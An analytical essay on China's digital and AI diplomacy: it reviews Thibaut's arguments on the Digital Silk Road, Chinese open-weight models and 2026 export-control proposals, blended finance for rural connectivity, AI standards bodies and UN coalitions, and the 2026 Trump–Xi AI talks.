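In *Discourse and Norms along China's Digital Silk Road*, Carrozza (2025) studied Chinese-language texts and found that officials present the programme as a means of advancing cyber sovereignty. She concludes that it serves China's geopolitical ambitions by making developing countries dependent on Chinese technology. Official texts are good evidence that Beijing wants more than sales, though weak evidence of what companies are trying to do. Beijing seems to have a general aim without a detailed plan, and Huawei's networks fit that aim much better than Alibaba's shops do. Cheng and Zeng finished their article in May 2023, before the turn to AI services, so they couldn't test the part of the programme that matters most here.

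### What can go wrong

The problems Thibaut lists fall mostly on the countries that buy the technology. Governments can acquire surveillance tools without public consent or effective oversight. Some Chinese loan contracts require a country to pay its earnings from commodity exports into accounts the lender controls, mostly in China. AidData, which studied Chinese lending in general rather than digital projects, found that in low-income exporting countries the balances in these accounts average more than 20 per cent of a year's public debt payments to foreign creditors. Tanzania's Chinese-financed broadband network brought more people online, but local firms got mainly low-value work and few Tanzanians learned to operate it.

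She presents these as weaknesses in China's approach, and they do cause political trouble. India, for example, has banned many Chinese apps. But a country that can't run its own network, or that owes money for it, is less able to change supplier, so some of these features probably make the model last longer.

### Chinese open models in late 2026

Since DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, observers have predicted that Beijing would stop Chinese companies from publishing their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the companies have kept publishing them. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot now offer cheaper, customisable alternatives to the closed models of OpenAI and Anthropic. Williams (2026) suggests in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that the US strategy of leading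 with the most advanced models could be losing ground to these cheaper models.

Start-ups and research institutions around the world have turned to Chinese models as an alternative to Silicon Valley's, and many now depend on them, according to *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion column in The Straits Times. If so, open models create some lock-in. But a company that has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever Beijing decides, whereas it could lose access to a service it rents from a Chinese supplier.

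On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Chan (2026) reports in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* that the controls could restrict models with at least two trillion parameters (a measure of size) or certain world-leading capabilities. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed that size. The draft exempts technology that is already public and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. It also does not cover access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry called such revisions routine and said they targeted no particular country. Public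 consultation ran until 15 November.

Two weeks before the draft, Fedasiuk (2026) argued in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* that China's most powerful models were unlikely to remain freely downloadable. According to the column in The Straits Times, the proposal demonstrates that Beijing can cut off the supply but is not a decision to do so. Companies may have their own reasons to stop offering models for free. Dina (2026), in *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says*, reports Goldman's view that Chinese labs could charge cloud platforms for hosting their models.

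If the draft takes effect, foreigners could still download smaller Chinese models but would have to rent the strongest ones. Those customers would continually depend on a Chinese supplier, which broadly fits Thibaut's account of lock-in. The draft also shows how much power the state has over companies that Cheng and Zeng found pursuing their own agendas. But the state is currently using that power to limit the spread of Chinese AI abroad, so spreading its technology cannot be its only goal.

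### Connecting the places that markets leave out

Thibaut's alternative begins with internet access, the bottom layer of the stack. In June 2026, she and Jochai Ben-Avie, an investor and technology policy adviser, argued that the United States and its allies should finance networks in places that China now serves almost alone. Their paper, *Financing the future of connectivity* (Thibaut and Ben-Avie 2026), appears on the Atlantic Council's website as *Financing the end of the digital divide*.

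They see this as a security issue because whoever runs a network may be able to see, and even alter, what passes over it. They cite the African Union's headquarters, where a Chinese-built computer network sent confidential data to China every day for five years, according to *Le Monde* in 2018. Thibaut's 2022 report gave no such example.

Nearly half the world's people have no internet connection or a poor one. Companies leave them out because a cable to a remote village is expensive and serves too few customers to give commercial investors an adequate return. Thibaut and Ben-Avie think investors also misjudge the risk by looking at the costs of the largest telecoms companies and overlooking small local providers that build more cheaply. In Brazil, where regulation favours small providers, they have 57 per cent of the market.

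These providers typically need $200,000 to $10 million. That is too much for most charities and too little for development banks, since a $2 million deal can take as much work as a $200 million one. Borrowing from the US government is also expensive. Its development lender, the US International Development Finance Corporation (DFC), charges about 2.5 percentage points more than it pays to borrow, according to one participant in the authors' workshops. On a $10 million loan, that adds $250,000 a year.

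But cheap Chinese loans have hidden costs. Another participant estimated that only 70 cents of each Chinese dollar reaches the infrastructure, and that around 80 per cent of recent projects above $10 million in Africa don't earn enough to repay their loans or meet expectations. These estimates come from unnamed people who finance connectivity themselves, though AidData has also found widespread repayment trouble among Belt and Road projects.

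### How blended finance would work

Thibaut and Ben-Avie want Washington to use blended finance rather than match Chinese subsidies. In blended finance, public funders take on part of a project's risk so that private investors will join. Suppose a government puts $12 million and pension funds put $88 million into a fund that lends to rural internet providers, and the government agrees to take the first losses. If $10 million of the loans go bad, the government bears the whole loss. If $20 million go bad, the government loses its $12 million and the pension funds lose $8 million, or about 9 per cent of their money, instead of the 20 per cent they would lose if losses were shared in proportion to investment.

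The SDG loan fund shows the scale that is possible. A Dutch development bank put in $111 million to take the first losses, and the MacArthur Foundation added a $25 million guarantee. Institutional investors led by the insurer Allianz then contributed about $1 billion, roughly seven dollars for each dollar of protection.

The plan has five pillars:

1. Reform the DFC so that it takes more risk, looks for deals instead of waiting for them, and rewards staff for attracting private money.
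2. Make networks easier to build, for instance by publishing maps of existing fibre so that new providers can see where to connect, and by helping regulators update their rules.
3. Build a market by funding three to five specialised intermediaries, which would raise large sums and lend them to small providers in manageable amounts.
4. Attract private capital with first-loss investments, guarantees and insurance against political risks.
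5. Work with allies, as when Australia, Japan and the United States jointly backed the Australian company Telstra's purchase of Digicel Pacific, the leading phone company in the South Pacific, in 2023.

The third pillar fills the most obvious gap. It could also benefit Connect Humanity, one of the intermediaries the report names, which Ben-Avie co-founded and used to run. He discloses this and says he no longer has an operational role there.

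Congress did part of this work in December 2025, when it reauthorised the DFC, raised its total commitment limit from $60 billion to $205 billion, let it operate in more middle-income countries and encouraged it to attract private investors. Thibaut and Ben-Avie welcome these changes but doubt that the agency is ready. One interviewee counted "maybe three people" there who knew how to do a connectivity deal. Congress authorised a $5 billion fund for buying shares in projects but did not appropriate the money. Because the DFC may keep and reinvest the returns, it could be tempted to favour profitable projects and neglect the risky ones that need it most. Government accounting rules also require it to set aside large sums for political risk insurance, which limits how much insurance it can offer.

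### Could the money rival China's?

On paper, about $10 billion of public protection could attract as much private money, at the SDG fund's ratio, as the $74 billion that AidData attributes to the Digital Silk Road up to 2021. The $10 billion is a twentieth of the DFC's new limit. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency, estimates that connecting everyone by 2030 would cost $2.6 trillion to $2.8 trillion. At the same ratio, governments would have to put more than $300 billion at risk.

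The ratio is probably too optimistic for small rural providers, which have little collateral and no long record of repaying loans. It also looks optimistic given the record of the G7's infrastructure partnership, which relied on private investors and launched with a target of $600 billion. Its planners had hoped for trillions, but it attracted tens of billions. Small loans are also slow to make. Lending $74 billion in amounts of no more than $10 million would take at least 7,400 deals, so the plan depends heavily on intermediaries.

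Even a well-funded programme would compete with only part of what China sells, because village networks don't replace a national 5G system or a government data centre. Thibaut and Ben-Avie also propose no rule about whose equipment the borrowers may buy, and Huawei already courts these providers. One expert told Thibaut and Ben-Avie that Western vendors would never send a team to a company with 10,000 subscribers, whereas Huawei would send one and then fly the company's engineers to Shenzhen for three weeks of training. Without a Western supplier willing to do the same, some of the money would pay for Huawei equipment.

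## Who will write the rules for AI, and what does she advise?

Whoever supplies them, a country's networks and AI systems need rules for how they connect, what data they keep and who may inspect them. Thibaut considers these rules the most tangible form of discourse power. In 2023 she named technical standards as China's main instrument for shaping governance. Her February 2026 brief extends the argument to AI and also describes a Chinese diplomatic campaign, much of it at the United Nations.

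### Technical standards

A technical standard is an agreed specification, such as the format in which a camera sends video to a server. Most standards are voluntary, but a company loses sales if its product doesn't fit the common one, and a government that requires a standard in its tenders shuts out every product that doesn't meet it. The firm whose design becomes the standard starts ahead of its rivals and may collect patent fees from them.

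Thibaut cites a 2021 national plan with the explicit goal of making Chinese standards the de facto international ones in priority high-tech fields, and 2024 guidelines with the same goal for AI. In 2025 Beijing named the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission as the core venues for AI standards.

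Thibaut worries most about the ITU, where governments hold the votes. Zhao Houlin of China led it from 2015 to 2022, and China and its allies have pushed to bring AI regulation within its remit. She fears this would favour opaque, state-led rules. But China did not keep the top post, which passed to an American, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, in January 2023.

Her evidence of progress is mostly counts. China had 108 standards agreements by the end of 2023, up from 81 in 2017, but an agreement between two standards bodies may do little more than ease trade. SenseTime takes part in more than 80 standards organisations and has led the drafting of over 200 standards, a total that includes both international and Chinese ones. These counts don't measure how many Chinese designs other countries have adopted.

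### Forums and coalitions

China has founded some of the forums where it promotes its ideas. At the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in December 2017, it signed an agreement on digital cooperation with Laos, Saudi Arabia, Serbia, Thailand, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. In 2024, China and Zambia set up a "group of friends" at the UN to promote AI capacity-building, which means helping countries acquire the skills and equipment to use AI. China also deals with whole regions, as it did in 2019 when it agreed on a statement about smart cities with the leaders of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN).

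Larger coalitions give Chinese positions more weight. In 2025 the BRICS group of emerging economies, which includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, called for global AI regulation under the UN. Its members disagree about much else, but Thibaut thinks AI is easy for them to agree on because they all dislike rules written by "exclusive" clubs. China also works with the Group of 77 (G77), a UN coalition of 134 developing countries. She writes that by speaking jointly with the group, China gets its preferences into positions that other governments regard as their own.

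Beijing may also be following the G77 as much as leading it, since the group dates from 1964 and was demanding technology transfer decades before China had any AI to offer. It is similarly unclear how much Chinese influence is shown by the resolution on AI capacity-building that China initiated and the General Assembly adopted unanimously in July 2024. Thibaut counts the resolution as a success for Beijing's framing, but Washington accepted it too, and the Assembly had adopted an American-led resolution on safe AI by consensus four months earlier.

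The framing determines what counts as a problem. If AI is treated as a development issue, the main problem is that poor countries lack it, and the remedy is equipment and training. If it is also treated as a sovereignty issue, each government decides how to use what it gets. Neither framing has an obvious place for a citizen whom the police have wrongly identified using facial recognition.

### The feedback loop

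Thibaut describes a self-reinforcing loop. Diplomacy helps Chinese firms win contracts. Once their equipment is in place, Chinese specifications become the practical choice for the next purchase. A government that depends on this equipment has a reason to support Chinese positions on AI governance, and its support makes further agreements easier.

Saudi Arabia, for example, signed the Wuzhen agreement in 2017. Alibaba later formed a cloud company with Saudi Telecom. Saudi Telecom holds 55 per cent and runs the business, while Alibaba licenses the core technology. Thibaut now lists Saudi Arabia, along with Ethiopia, Nigeria, Vietnam, Serbia and Cuba, among the countries that often support China in UN debates on AI. She attributes their support to pragmatism, including their dependence on Chinese infrastructure, rather than to ideology.

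The Saudi sequence fits the loop, but an absolute monarchy has its own reasons to prefer state control of AI, with or without a Chinese data centre. Kenya fits less well. It bought Huawei's Safe City surveillance system, but it isn't one of Thibaut's six aligned countries or on her list of the group of friends' 28 members. Four of the six aligned countries aren't on that list either. The standards step is the least certain part of the loop. Thibaut writes that Chinese infrastructure will be hard to replace "particularly if" China requires buyers to adopt its standards, but in her chapter on standards she names no country that has accepted such a requirement.

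### Six recommendations

Thibaut advises democracies to make developing countries a better offer rather than try to counter China in every forum. She says the parts of that offer should work with other suppliers' products, so that a buyer can change one part without replacing the rest. Her six recommendations cover what to say, what to offer and where to work.

| Purpose | Recommendation | One of her examples |
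|---|---|---|
| What to say | Present AI as a means of development | Projects in farming, health care and education |
| What to say | Write AI norms together with the countries concerned | Regional charters with the African Union or ASEAN |
| What to offer | Pair talks on governance with infrastructure and cloud services | Estonia's public digital systems as an open-source blueprint |
| What to offer | Train officials, engineers and researchers | AI governance fellowships at Western institutions |
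| What to offer | Create a single, recognisable programme of legal, technical and financial help | A "Digital Commons Fund" for civil society and local technology |
| Where to work | Strengthen trusted international bodies and contest Chinese influence in others | Co-chairs from the Global South in standards forums |

The offer matters most, because Thibaut attributes China's appeal to how quickly and cheaply it delivers. But she gives no cost for any of her six recommendations, and she concedes that the G7's infrastructure partnership is underfunded compared with the Belt and Road. Her preference for modular systems also conflicts with her demand for speed. A Chinese bundle is quick to install partly because one supplier makes the parts work together. A ministry that buys from five suppliers needs its own engineers to do that, and a shortage of such engineers is one reason it wanted the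 bundle. The training programme would help, but it would take years.

The venues Thibaut recommends also have drawbacks. She suggests UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, because developing countries trust it, but in July 2025 the United States announced that it would leave at the end of 2026. She also recommends the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of principles and reporting rules for advanced AI that began in the G7. Its Friends Group has 56 members, but she reports that some governments in the Global South think the process may not welcome their views. That makes it better suited to building agreement among democracies than to persuading other countries.

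### Development before "democratic values"

Thibaut argues that talk of development will persuade more governments than talk of "safety" or "democratic values" alone. Ministers in poor countries need to provide jobs and working public services, and many won't see AI governance as their concern unless someone connects it to development goals they already accept. Western governments' own record on surveillance and the use of other people's data also hurts their credibility. Some people in Africa and Latin America call the EU's conditions on digital cooperation "digital paternalism".

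One objection to this advice is that it concedes the argument over rights. Chinese diplomats already present AI as a development issue, which helps them keep individual rights in the background. Thibaut describes this happening at UNESCO, where Chinese experts helped draft the 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. China promotes interpretations of the text that put state responsibility and development ahead of enforcing individual rights. If democracies adopt the same vocabulary, they will find it harder to object when a government builds a surveillance system and calls it development.

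Thibaut's partial answer is to use terms such as "AI accountability" and "data justice", which leave room for claims against a government, and to have democracies help countries write data protection laws and audit AI for risks. Those laws can protect journalists even if a parliament passes them to attract investment.

The harder case is a government that wants facial recognition for its police. A democracy that refuses to supply it may lose the contract to a Chinese firm, but supplying it without conditions would be much the same as what China offers. Thibaut says China's lack of conditions is part of its appeal and warns democracies against imposing external models, but she doesn't specify in her recommendations what they should refuse to supply. That omission concedes more on rights than her choice of words does.

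### What does Beijing fear from AI?

China's AI diplomacy also addresses the technology's dangers, and analysts disagree about its motives. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that warns of human extinction from AI, collected Chinese officials' statements in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). They include a call for the world to "ensure that risks beyond human control do not occur". The institute wants an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence, so it has a reason to look for encouraging signs.

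The Bloomberg columnist Thorbecke (2026), in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*, discusses an essay that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published in September. Chen worried first about deepfakes and influence operations that could upset social stability, and then about cyber threats. He didn't mention extinction. His concerns resemble those in Document No. 9, the 2013 party paper that Thibaut cites. But a security minister would probably put social stability first whatever his colleagues thought about rogue AI.

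Some Chinese executives think the most serious risks are still some way off for them. Thorbecke (2026) reported in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the dangers that American companies were debating. Xu suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up.

Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China policy in the Biden administration, gives a more tactical explanation in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* He recalls that Beijing at first gave American proposals to discuss AI safety "the cold shoulder", then gradually realised that talking had no major downside. Thibaut explains China's behaviour at international summits similarly. She thinks China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023 to avoid being left out of an important conversation. If they are right, China's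 willingness to talk is weak evidence of how much its leaders fear AI.

### The September dispatch

On 14 September 2026, nine days before Xi arrived in Washington, the Atlantic Council published Thibaut's view of the coming summit in *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), whose full title also warns against writing the two leaders off. According to the summary line, the piece came out then because fears of catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the leaders' agenda.

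American AI companies had raised those fears too. Earlier that month Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced a precautionary slowdown but warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. Sam Altman of OpenAI also scaled back his company's development. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, urged Washington to test whether Beijing would discuss slowing down too, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already dismissed the idea on 8 September.

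Neither government showed any interest. On the day the dispatch appeared, Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president, and China's foreign ministry called the American debate "fear-mongering". *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reports that many in China saw the calls for a slowdown as an attempt to preserve America's lead.

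### What the talks produced

The two governments had prepared for this in May, when Trump met Xi in Beijing. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) supported putting AI on the meeting's agenda because people can misuse a powerful model anywhere, whether a company built it in San Francisco or Shenzhen. Officials from both countries held AI talks shortly before the September summit, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

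The summit produced a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The two sides also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications. The White House announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a second round in November. It also said both countries would call the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University explained the modest results in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). She said both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete with each other.

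The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in November Bessent said the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing AI. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that officials had still not said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after a warning. Unless the two governments agree on what counts as a serious incident, each can decide that its own accidents don't qualify.

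Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent announced the most substantial result so far, an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Its scope is unclear from his remarks, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He referred first to "any military decisions" and then to "major" military actions, which might not include an individual drone strike. Even so, the agreement goes further than the one Joe Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

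Competition continued alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in data centres abroad.

The forecast in Thibaut's title has held up, since the leaders reached some agreement but did not agree to slow AI down. It was a safe forecast, because only a treaty to slow AI or a complete breakdown would have proved it wrong. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal*, also expected narrow cooperation and no sweeping deal.

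The talks are harder to reconcile with China's diplomacy elsewhere. Chinese diplomats at the UN object to exclusive clubs, yet the alert channel has only two members, and the other G77 countries may not hear about an incident that could affect them. Governments that followed Thibaut's advice could offer to open such a channel to developing countries. They would probably have to do so without the United States, because Trump rejected global AI regulation at the November meetings while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
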